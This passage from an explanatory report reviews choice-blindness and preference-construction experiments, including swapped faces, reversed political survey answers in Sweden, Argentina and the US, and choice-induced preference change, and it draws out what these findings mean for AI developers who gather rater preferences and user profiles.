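It is less clear how long such a precedent lasts, since the noise experiments took only about 25 minutes. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied a related effect, in which people's preferences shift as they make a decision, and found that the shifts had disappeared after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later ones. An assistant therefore learns more from a matching answer if it repeats the question after a week than if it repeats it after a minute.

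### Plott's reply

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversal, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. On this view, their answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive or confused, but their choices become consistent with practice, feedback and a real reason to care. The laboratory results would then describe people who are new to the task.

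The best evidence for this comes from experiments with repeated markets. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of these studies is James Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether made reversals less common. Either way, people in these markets behaved much more as economic theory predicts.

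But people could become consistent without discovering what they prefer. A person who loses money by pricing the long shot above the safe bet can stop the losses equally well by lowering the price or switching the choice. Bidders may also copy each other. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids in response to the market price. In their own auctions, groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to the noise. Over nine rounds, bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups that had started from 10 cents did not draw closer to those that had started from a dollar.

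If people were discovering a preference, their prices should have converged wherever they started. Plott could fairly answer that nine rounds with a strange noise is not much experience, and that people who regularly trade something have had far more time to learn what it is worth to them.

Attempts to repeat the experiments with ordinary products give him some support. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), used the same manipulation as Ariely and colleagues and found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. They suggest that valuations of lotteries may be stable because people are fairly familiar with risky choices about money. But not every reported failure is convincing. When Maniadis and two other colleagues reported failing to replicate the original, the psychologists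 Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. An arbitrary number probably has some effect on what people will pay, but the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

The lottery result is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about familiarity. Lichtenstein and Slovic used gambles to demonstrate preference reversal, even among people in a casino. So people's valuation of a gamble can resist the influence of an irrelevant number and still depend heavily on whether they choose or set a price. A developer who finds that raters pass one test of stability can't assume they would pass another.

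Construction affects preferences least when one option is plainly better, as with the two wines, or when people have dealt with the options many times and seen the results. It affects them most when the options are unfamiliar, when each is better in a different way, and when people must answer on a scale that resembles one attribute more than the others. Many comparisons in chatbot training fall into this second group. Raters practise the task, but the pair of responses is usually new, and they rarely have to live with the one they pick. They do not always score the same material the same way, and a company could try to fix that by rewarding agreement. The noise auctions suggest this is risky, because each group there also came to agree on a price, but that price depended on the number the group had started with.

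## Political surveys handed back with the answers reversed

Few people have thought much about strangers' faces, jam or gambles before a researcher asks about them. In a 2006 commentary on the face experiments, Moore and Haggard objected that people hardly care which stranger is more attractive, and said that choice blindness about moral questions would be more convincing. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, describes how he and his colleagues took up the challenge. To reverse survey answers, they tried tiny magnets, vanishing ink and a marker hidden in a false thumb before settling on paper and glue.

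### The moral survey

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. People rated 12 statements, spread over two pages, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism, or whether it is right to hide immigrants who face deportation.

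Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered the same statements with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back, their ratings were in the same place but now beside the reversed statements. Someone who had given an 8 to the claim that email surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now appeared to have given an 8 to the claim that it "ought to be permitted".

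The experimenter asked each participant to read three of the first-page statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain the ratings. To avoid misunderstanding, the experimenter restated the apparent position, as in "so you do agree that...". Participants could easily correct a rating, since ticking the wrong box is a common mistake and the experimenters had promised not to argue with or judge anyone.

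Participants detected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting those who claimed only afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Detection was lower for jam and tea, at about a third of the swaps even by the loosest measure. Still, 69% of participants in the political survey accepted at least one of their two reversals. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and people who objected said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

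People missed reversals even when their opinions were fairly strong. Ratings in the undetected trials averaged 2.8 on one side of the scale and 7.2 on the other, so a typical undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points. People caught more reversals when they had given extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Hall and colleagues point out that this comparison mixes the strength of an opinion with the size of the change, because reversing a 9 produces a 1, while reversing a 6 produces a 4.

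Three independent raters then read transcripts of the explanations, with any mention of the direction of the rating removed, and estimated each speaker's position on the nine-point scale. When participants had accepted a reversal, these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed rating, compared with 0.59 for ordinary answers. In at least one explanation, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed. This is better evidence of confabulation than most of the reasons people gave for choosing a face, because praise for someone's eyes could apply to either woman, while an argument for allowing surveillance isn't an argument for banning it.

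Hall and colleagues consider two explanations and object to both. The first is that an opinion is not real if its owner will argue against it minutes later, but this would mean that about half of Swedes have no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. The second is that the rating scale failed to capture people's true opinions. But participants argued convincingly for the reversed rating, and survey researchers routinely rely on much more obscure questions and much smaller differences than 4.4 points on a nine-point scale.

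The idea of a constructed preference avoids both problems. Most adults know some arguments for and against state surveillance, and seeing their own 8 beside the word "permitted" could easily bring the arguments in favour to mind. The original rating may also have come from whatever the first wording brought to mind. The survey can't establish this, however, since a participant could have held a firm view, marked it correctly, and then trusted the page more than their memory.

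### The Swedish election

During the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether altered answers could also affect how people intended to vote (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They recruited 162 people in Malmö and Lund. They excluded two because the glued paper fell off during the discussion, leaving 113 people with altered answers and 47 controls.

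Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line that ran from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservatives, with undecided at the midpoint. They then marked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the two coalitions, such as that petrol taxes should rise or that the wealth tax should return. Meanwhile the experimenter watched, filled in a second set of answers favouring the other coalition, and hid it under a notebook. When the participant handed back the form, the experimenter laid the notebook on top, and the false answers, which had an adhesive backing, stuck over the real ones.

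The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 of the 12 answers, moving each about 36 mm on its 100 mm scale. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 0.9 of those, or 22%. The 22% excludes the other altered answers, which never came up for discussion. Forty-seven percent of participants corrected nothing, and only one suspected that somebody had tampered with her answers.

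The experimenter then laid a transparent sheet, coloured red for the left and blue for the right, over the form and added up the score with the participant. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their voting intention or, if they had been undecided, their real answers. All of them accepted the total as their own. Hall and colleagues say this follows almost automatically, because the adding-up happened in plain view and the participants already believed the answers were theirs.

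Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. It had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition that the altered score favoured, compared with 1.72 mm in the control group. People with more lopsided altered scores tended to move further, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the participants with altered answers were open to changing coalition, and contrasted this with polls that found about 10% of voters undecided. The 48% combines four groups, whose rounded shares add up to 47%:

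- 10% went from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, moving 71 mm on average.
- 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.
- 6% went from being undecided to supporting a coalition.
- 12% were undecided both before and after.

Those who were undecided throughout may well have been open to persuasion, but the altered survey did not make them so. At the outset, 18% of the group were undecided, including those who later picked a side, compared with 10% in the polls. The 29% who left a coalition they had supported are a better measure of how far false answers could weaken an existing commitment. Strandberg's thesis gives a different total, 45%, for people who moved in the direction of the manipulation. That figure fits a count that leaves out those who were undecided throughout and adds another 10% who moved at least 20 mm without changing category.

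Nobody knows how any of these people voted. The experimenters had to explain the trick to everyone immediately afterwards because a real election was under way. Hall and colleagues believe their figure is too low, because participants had already marked their voting intention once and had a reason to stay consistent. But participants had also just agreed aloud that their answers favoured the other side, which gave them a reason to change their voting intention.

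About half of the participants who did not move said they had ignored the score because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. One was relieved to learn about the trick and exclaimed, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

### The Argentine election

Five years later, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues in Buenos Aires adapted the experiment for the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, between Daniel Scioli of the governing party and Mauricio Macri of the opposition. They ran it both on the street and online, and reported it in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017).

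Three trained magicians tested 56 people on the street, using the Swedish method, including the transparent sheet for adding up the score. Participants detected 53 of the 131 altered answers they discussed (40%) and, like the Swedes, put these down to their own mistakes. But nobody who had named a candidate at the start switched to the other.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If Argentines had switched as often as the 10% of Swedes who crossed from one side to the other, the probability of seeing no switches among 50 people would be about 0.5%. The experiments differed in other ways, though, and one difference is how many altered answers each person accepted during the discussion:

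| Averages per person | Sweden | Argentina, on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers discussed | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Altered answers corrected | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Altered answers accepted | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The Swedes thus accepted about twice as many opinions they had not expressed. The statements were also less closely connected to the vote in Argentina. In Sweden, the researchers took them from the coalitions' official platforms. Argentine parties do not line up neatly from left to right, and the candidates had published no detailed programme, so Rieznik and colleagues chose statements that separated supporters and opponents of the outgoing president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. Some participants explained afterwards that the questions hadn't touched on their political beliefs. Others ruled out voting for the other party because of their feelings about it.

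The two studies also recorded voting intentions differently. Swedes marked a point on a line, while Argentines named a candidate or said they would cast a blank or spoiled ballot. Only the Swedish study could therefore detect a drift from strong to mild support.

The online experiment was far larger, with 3,106 participants, most of whom came through a popular science site's social media posts. They answered 12 questions and then saw four of their answers again, one at a time. For most participants, the program had moved the second and fourth of these answers just across the midpoint, to 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated their confidence in each displayed answer and then said whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers unchallenged. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so a few of the apparent detections were probably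 ordinary changes of mind.

The 55% rate per answer is the safest one to use. Rieznik and colleagues also report that 74% of participants detected at least one alteration and 36% detected neither, but these figures can't both be right because they add up to 110%. The 55% may still be slightly too high, because 33% of people in the altered group quit before the end, compared with 27% in the control group, and those who noticed something odd may have been more likely to leave.

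After the questions, the website told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions to be closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. It showed this result regardless of their answers and corrections, and the researchers added phrases such as "machine learning" to make it sound scientific. Only 5% of this group changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group. Given the group sizes, the true effect probably lies between a one-point decrease and a three-point increase.

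The Swedish participants had watched the experimenter add up what looked like their own answers, so they couldn't reject the total without rejecting the answers. Visitors to the Argentine website could decide that the algorithm was wrong, and those who had just corrected two answers had good reason to. But the scoring method can't fully explain the difference between the countries, because the participants in Buenos Aires also watched their answers being added up, and they didn't switch either.

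### Lower confidence in altered answers

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers, even when they chose not to change them. Average confidence in these answers was 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers at a similar distance from the midpoint. The gap appeared for all 12 statements.

The comparison with similarly placed answers matters because the program always displayed an altered answer as a mild opinion, and people are less sure of mild opinions. A second result doesn't include that comparison. Among the 816 people who challenged neither alteration, 60% were less confident in their two altered answers than in their two unaltered ones, but this could be partly because the altered answers looked milder.

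The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that part of the brain monitors people's explanations of their own choices without their awareness. The six-point gap suggests that people registered the alteration in some way, but it doesn't show that they did so unconsciously. Someone who consciously doubted an answer could have lowered the confidence slider and then decided that changing the answer wasn't worth the trouble.

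An email assistant might therefore learn more by asking "You prefer short emails. How sure are you?" than by asking only for a yes or no. But an average gap of six points across thousands of answers is probably too small to show whether one particular saved preference is wrong.

### American voters who learned they were open-minded

In 2016, the Lund group and colleagues tried the method on opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but made people's answers more moderate instead of reversing them. They recruited people in New York during the week of the first presidential debate, some of them near the debate itself (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020, *Depolarizing American voters*). Participants compared the candidates on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness, experience and diplomacy, by marking a line between their photographs. For 69 of the 122 people in the final sample, the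 experimenter then covered the answers with a strip on which most of the stronger ratings had moved towards the middle.

People corrected only 12% of the altered ratings that they discussed. A transparent sheet then marked the middle 30% of each line as "open-minded". By this count, 25% of the group had given mostly open-minded answers before the alteration, and 97% appeared to have done so afterwards. When the experimenter asked them why, 94% gave reasons for being open-minded. One man who had heavily favoured Trump said of the two candidates, "I don't really stand for either of them."

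Some of this agreement may have come from the label, since most people like to think of themselves as open-minded. Strandberg and colleagues admit that the result might have been different if they had called participants "wishy-washy".

The participants' overall judgment of the candidates did not become more moderate. When they rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader, the gap between Clinton and Trump averaged 53 points out of 100 for people whose answers had been altered and 48 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

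Almost 90% of the New York sample planned to vote for Clinton, so the researchers repeated the experiment online, a few days before the election, with 498 people from across the political spectrum. On average, Clinton supporters corrected 2.3 of their five altered ratings and Trump supporters corrected 2.4. A little over 70% of each group justified the open-mindedness suggested by their altered ratings. Again, the alteration had no clear effect on which candidate people favoured overall.

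This experiment is a weaker test of allegiance than the Swedish one. A Clinton supporter whose ratings moved to the middle had reason to be less enthusiastic about Clinton, but not to prefer Trump. The results show that people can describe themselves as moderate without becoming more moderate about the candidates.

### When people correct an answer

Participants in the American study corrected 12% of the altered ratings on paper and 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues think this may be because people are used to websites malfunctioning, whereas marks on paper don't normally change by themselves. People who see several surprising answers in their own hand must conclude either that they hold those opinions or that they made a series of large mistakes on a simple form. Online, they can blame the software. But the online experiment also told people to check their answers, didn't ask them to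 explain each one aloud, and took place closer to the election.

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that varied how competent the experimenter seemed. People were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter appeared less reliable, which supports the idea that trust affects whether people report one. If the same is true of software, users may correct fewer of an assistant's mistaken records as it becomes more reliable in other ways.

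People were also more likely to notice changes to answers they felt strongly about. In the Argentine online experiment, they caught about 25% of alterations to their mildest answers, and the rate rose by more than 40 percentage points as agreement or disagreement became stronger. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to fool someone about a strongly held view. That seems too strong, because a rise of that size could still leave about a third of alterations undetected, similar to the 31% of altered extreme ratings that went undetected in the moral survey.

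People were also better at noticing altered answers on the issues most central to their side. Government supporters were more likely than opposition voters to notice altered answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were more likely to notice altered answers about government corruption.

Other ways of identifying people with firm opinions have worked badly. Strandberg describes a study that used short, divisive statements, such as that Sweden should abolish its monarchy, and in which the software could change an answer from 99% to 1%. Participants corrected 58% of the alterations. Stronger answers were more likely to be corrected, but asking people how important the issue was to them, how certain they were, or how interested they were in politics did not improve predictions of which alterations they would correct. Politicians and political commentators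 who took part in the group's studies also failed to correct altered answers.

This is a problem for any developer who tries to separate firm preferences from weak ones by asking raters how sure they are. A rater's certainty may come from looking at the answer they have just given, in which case it adds little to that answer. Strandberg offers this explanation for his own results. Like Johansson, he thinks that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, which includes marking a questionnaire. He follows the psychologist Daryl Bem in adding that they do so when their inner sense of the attitude is weak or ambiguous.

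One of Strandberg's examples fits this account well. A woman marked 93% agreement with the statement that Sweden should bring back a tax on the rich, and the software changed her answer to 15%. She then explained that people who earn more have often studied and invested a lot, and that "you shouldn't get punished for that". She may already have known this familiar argument, and perhaps felt some of its force, when she marked 93%.

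### Issues and allegiances

People often accept altered answers on single issues without objecting, with non-detection rates between about 40% and 88% in these studies. Their opinions on those issues can also shift as a result. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that some of the change remained a week later. Party and candidate allegiance shifted substantially only in the Swedish study.

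The most likely reason is that a vote depends on much more than policies. People in Sweden and Argentina who kept their allegiance cited their identity, their past votes or their feelings about the other party, and the experimenters had altered none of these. A person's answer on petrol tax may rest on only a few considerations, and being shown a false answer can bring the opposing ones to mind.

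The method can also affect answers about deep commitments. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Many participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had said, and religious people were no less likely than atheists to detect the change. The attitudes participants expressed later moved towards the altered answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. But these answers don't show whether an altered questionnaire would lead anyone to join or leave a church, which is closer to the question of whether it would change their vote.

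Most of the answers that AI developers collect resemble the survey answers on single issues. A rater who prefers one reply to another, or a user who clicks the shorter draft, is rarely expressing an allegiance that would help them notice a mistaken record. An assistant could combine dozens of such clicks into a profile, show it to the user and ask whether it looks right. The Swedish participants approved a similar summary of their political views even though, on average, about six of the twelve answers behind it were still false after corrections. The user's approval would therefore be poor evidence that the profile was accurate.

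## Whether defending a choice they never made changes what people want later

If a user approves a false profile but still wants what they wanted before, the only problem is that the assistant's record is wrong. But approving or explaining the profile might move the user's preferences towards it, which would make the profile more accurate, and later answers would then seem to confirm it. The Swedish election experiment couldn't test for a lasting change because it debriefed participants immediately. In other experiments, researchers have waited minutes, days or weeks before asking participants again.

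### The older claim that choosing changes preferences

Psychologists had argued since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they valued about equally, then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, which is called spreading. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Someone who has just turned down a poster they quite liked can ease the discomfort by liking it less.

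*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that the free-choice design can widen the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options even if choosing doesn't change preferences. A single rating measures a preference imperfectly, and the choice reveals more about what the person liked all along.

Suppose 100 people rate two posters, A and B, and all of them give both a 6. Half of them actually like A at 7 and B at 5, and the other half the reverse, but their first ratings were careless. When asked to choose, 80 pick the poster they prefer and 20 pick the other by mistake. They then rate both posters again, this time accurately, so the chosen poster leads by 2 points for the 80 and trails by 2 for the 20. Its average lead is (80 × 2 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 1.2 points. The lead was zero before the choice, so a researcher would conclude that choosing widened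 the gap, although nobody's preferences had changed. The same 1.2-point lead would appear if people gave their second ratings before choosing.

Chen and Risen ran that last version with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, and the other half chose only after the second. When the choice came between the rankings, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in favour of the chosen one. When the choice came last, and so could not have affected the rankings, they still moved apart by 1.75 places. In a second experiment, students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came last. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, so choosing may have had some effect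 of its own.

They found the same error in a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Children who liked three items equally picked one (A) over another (B), then chose between B and the third (C). They took B only 37% of the time, and the researchers read anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the items ABC, ACB or CAB. Two of these three orders put C above B, so a child whose tastes never changed should take B about a third of the time.

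Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the old design always produces spreading. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is wrong by building a model that meets all its assumptions but can produce negative spreading. The claim does hold when both items start with the same rating, as in the poster example, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed. Researchers have since developed designs that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled the results of such experiments in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) and found that choosing does change preferences.

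Swap trials are one way around the problem. People pick the face they like better on both swap and ordinary trials, so their picks reveal equally much about their tastes. The trials differ only in which face the experimenter then hands back, which is chosen at random. If people later rate the faces differently after swap trials than after ordinary ones, something that happened after the choice must have caused the difference.

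### Faces, minutes and weeks later

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 40 people, mostly students, with the card trick. Participants chose one face from each of 15 pairs and gave reasons for six of their choices. In three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the faces. After each explanation, participants rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, then the other face. They went through all 15 pairs again without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own. The researchers kept all the swap trials in the analysis, including the third or so that participants had detected. Dropping the detected trials would have brought back the kind of selection that Chen and Risen had criticised.

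| | Ordinary trials | Swap trials |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the face first chosen, rated right after the explanation | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Same face chosen the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Lead of the face first chosen, in the final ratings | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

When people hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time and chose the face they had first rejected the rest of the time. The final ratings changed mostly for the rejected face, which averaged 5.2 after a swap and 4.6 otherwise.

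The ordinary trials also repeated the question, which the earlier experiments with faces and jam did not do. The 93% match between first and second choices suggests that people had settled preferences about the faces, though some may have been repeating themselves, because they had explained and rated each choice only minutes earlier. In a second experiment without the ratings, the match on ordinary trials was 83.3%.

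That second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face only because they had looked at it for longer. Twenty people did the swap task, and 20 others spent ten seconds looking at a face they knew they had rejected. The swap group repeated 61.6% of their choices after a swap. The other group repeated 78.3% after looking at the rejected face and 88.3% after looking at the chosen one. Repeat choices fell by about 22 points after a swap and by ten after exposure to the rejected face. Johansson and colleagues conclude from the swap's larger effect that exposure cannot be the mechanism, but it could still be part of it. The ten-point drop could be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out an effect of exposure.

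Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) make a more specific criticism in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. In the first face experiment, participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Anyone who lazily gave the first face the higher number would seem to have changed their mind, and that number could have influenced the final ratings. This doesn't explain the drop in repeated choices in the second experiment, which had no ratings, but it makes the first table's largest contrast less reliable.

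Taya and colleagues removed the problem by collecting all the ratings at the end. In Singapore, 32 people chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. On ten trials they only chose, on five they also typed reasons for their real choice, and on the other five they typed reasons for a swapped face. About six minutes later, they rated each face on its own. They rated the face they had originally chosen higher than the rejected one by 0.68 standard deviations when they had only chosen, by 0.91 when they had explained their real choice, and by 0.38 when they had explained a swapped face.

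Of the 32 people, 25 rated the faces again online 9 to 29 days later (16 on average). The three leads were now 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swap had disappeared, as had the boost from explaining a real choice. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting change. These people also had no reason to think about the faces in the meantime, and forgetting which one they had supposedly chosen would be enough to undo the effect.

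### Political opinions after a week

Political opinions might last longer or resist change altogether. Strandberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two experiments on students at Lund. The final sample was 140 people in the first experiment and 232 in the second, which repeated the first and added some measures.

Each person answered 12 statements on a tablet, using a scale from 0 to 100, and marked how confident they were. The statements were detailed proposals about health care, education and the environment, such as moving control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then said that the tablet would show four of the answers again. The software had moved two of the four across the middle of the scale, to a random point between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

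The researchers randomly assigned people to a "confirm" or an "explain" group. People in the confirm group read each statement aloud and said where their mark was and whether they agreed. People in the explain group did the same, and the experimenter then asked why they held that view, without discussing or challenging their reasons. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. A few minutes later, everyone filled in a paper survey that mixed some of the old statements with new ones, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers revealed the alterations only after the second survey.

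Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. Strandberg and colleagues also fitted a model to both experiments together. Adding up its coefficients gives the average distance that answers moved towards the false position, in millimetres on a 100 mm scale:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the altered answer, confirm group | 20 | 10 |
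| Accepted the altered answer, explain group | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the altered answer, confirm group | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected the altered answer, explain group | 4 | 2 |

A week after accepting an altered answer, 41% of people in the first experiment and 47% in the second gave an answer on the other side of the midline from their original one, versus 12% and 17% for unaltered answers. Strandberg and colleagues compare their result with a study in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved attitudes towards transgender people by about 10 points out of 100.

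As in the earlier political studies, people corrected extreme answers more often. They had also been more confident about the answers they corrected. In the second experiment, people with more analytical skill, measured by three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, also made more corrections. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, though 10 is the answer that comes to mind. Each puzzle solved raised the odds of a correction by about half, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 60% chance. Skill made no clear difference to how far people's opinions then moved.

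People who described themselves as more engaged in politics were no better at correcting the answers. Party members had a higher estimated correction rate, but there were only about 18 of them and the difference could have been chance. The result for analytical skill also needs replicating. Taya and colleagues found no link between performance on the same puzzles and noticing a swapped face, though in a much smaller sample. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking corrected no more political answers than others. This is compatible with the political result for analytical skill, because people can enjoy hard thinking without being good at it.

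### Whether giving reasons fixes an opinion

Strandberg and colleagues conclude that the shift is much larger when people explain the false answer. Strandberg makes this a central claim of his thesis, where he argues that confabulation plays an important part in the change. The table seems to support this, since the explain group moved 10 mm further at both points in time, but only some of the comparisons behind the conclusion are between randomly assigned groups.

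Within minutes, people's answers had moved about 12 or 13 mm further on altered statements than on unaltered ones, counting every altered answer, corrected or not. After a week, the difference was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. Because the software chose at random which of a person's answers to alter, this is good evidence that showing people a false record changes what they say later.

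The researchers also assigned participants to the explain and confirm groups at random. Across all altered answers, the explain group moved only about 3 mm further than the confirm group in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). The true difference could be zero or as much as about 8 mm.

The 10 mm gap appears only when the corrected answers are left out. People decide whether to correct an answer after the experimenter starts treating the two groups differently, so the people who accepted altered answers in one group may differ from those who accepted them in the other. The explain group corrected about 55% of the altered answers and the confirm group about 45%, although this difference wasn't statistically reliable either.

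With 100 altered answers in each group, people in the confirm group accept 55, and their opinions on those shift by 20 mm on average, or 1,100 mm in total. If explaining doesn't affect opinions but makes people notice ten more altered answers, and those ten opinions would hardly have moved anyway, the remaining 45 accepted answers still account for about 1,100 mm, an average of 24 mm. Selection alone would then add about 4 of the 10 extra millimetres in the group that gave reasons. The other 6 could come from a real effect of giving reasons or from some other difference between the people who accepted. It seems most likely that the effect is real but smaller than published.

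If giving reasons were what fixed people's opinions, those who argued for longer should have moved further. The researchers timed the explanations in the second experiment, which ranged from 36 to 255 seconds. Among people who accepted the false answer, those who talked longer did not move noticeably further. Among those who eventually corrected it, longer explanations were associated with a larger shift towards the false position. The researchers noticed informally that these people often began to argue for the false answer before backtracking, and arguing may have had a lasting effect on their opinions. But people who were already torn would also have taken longer.

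The face experiments can't show whether defending a choice changes later preferences, because everyone who received a swapped face had to explain why they had chosen it. Johansson and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of believing one made a choice from the effect of explaining it. The political experiments had no silent group either, because people who only confirmed an answer still had to read it aloud and say they agreed.

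A week is also a short time, and the study's design makes the result hard to interpret. The paper survey a few minutes after the alteration let people write down the shifted opinion themselves, without any trick. When they repeated that opinion a week later, they may have been following this second answer as much as the false one. A group that skipped the first paper survey would have shown how much it contributed.

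The shift also shrank by about 10 mm in a week in both groups. Two measurements can't show whether it would have levelled off or disappeared by the end of the month. Taya and colleagues found no shift after about 16 days. By contrast, Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sharot and others asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too fast to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, yet people later rated the destination they had "chosen" more highly, and some of the change lasted up to three years.

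The experiments also didn't measure behaviour. The students changed their marks on a survey, but nobody knows whether they would have signed a petition or argued differently with a friend. Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the change as irrational, since a person's own survey answer is normally good evidence of what they think. They suggest that people weigh the answer they remember against the one they are shown and settle between them, roughly halfway at first. If so, part of the shift comes from a changed belief about the earlier answer, and that part should fade if the person learns that the record was false. The experiments couldn't show whether it does, because the researchers debriefed people only after the last survey.

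### Following an answer with "why?"

When the recorded answer is right, asking for reasons seems fairly harmless. Unaltered political answers barely moved in either group, even after a week. But Taya and colleagues found a boost for faces, which suggests that a preference measured just after someone has justified it may look stronger than it is.

When the record of a choice is wrong, asking "why?" may lead a few more people to notice the error, judging by the ten-point difference in corrections. Those who don't notice will give reasons for something they never chose, and may move further towards it than if they had only accepted the record. Repeating the question a week later doesn't solve this. Nearly half of the people who had accepted a false political answer were still on the opposite side from their original answer by then, so an assistant that asked again would often find that the user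 agreed with its mistake.

Preferences can change this way without a trick. Johansson and colleagues point out that a person who prefers A may choose B by a momentary slip, infer from the choice that they like B, and then come to like it more. Raters who compare responses quickly must make some of these slips, and a company that asks them to justify each choice also asks them to defend the slips. The written reasons would make the slips look deliberate, so a reviewer who used the reasons to find careless ratings would probably miss them.

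## Whether people miss the switch or only keep quiet about it

A non-detection rate counts people who said nothing, but Moore and Haggard pointed out in 2006 that participants might notice a swap and not mention it. Researchers can't easily check at the time, because asking whether the picture has changed gives the trick away. The difference matters when an assistant shows its user a false profile, because a user who noticed the mistake may only need a reason to speak up, while one who missed it can't correct it.

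### A surprise memory test

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to find out whether participants who say nothing about a switch have noticed it. In their first experiment, at the University of Tübingen, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a competition. A picture then appeared for five seconds, and on 16 of the trials participants had to explain aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those 16, the computer showed the photograph they had rejected.

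Participants reported 56% of the 328 swaps at the time. After the last trial, the researchers revealed the trick and gave everyone a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order. Participants had not expected a memory test, but they identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly marked only 3% of the others.

They marked 83% of the swaps they had let pass, almost as many as the 86% they marked of those they had reported. The gap between noticing and speaking was widest for the first swap, when only 10 of the 41 people objected but 31 later identified it.

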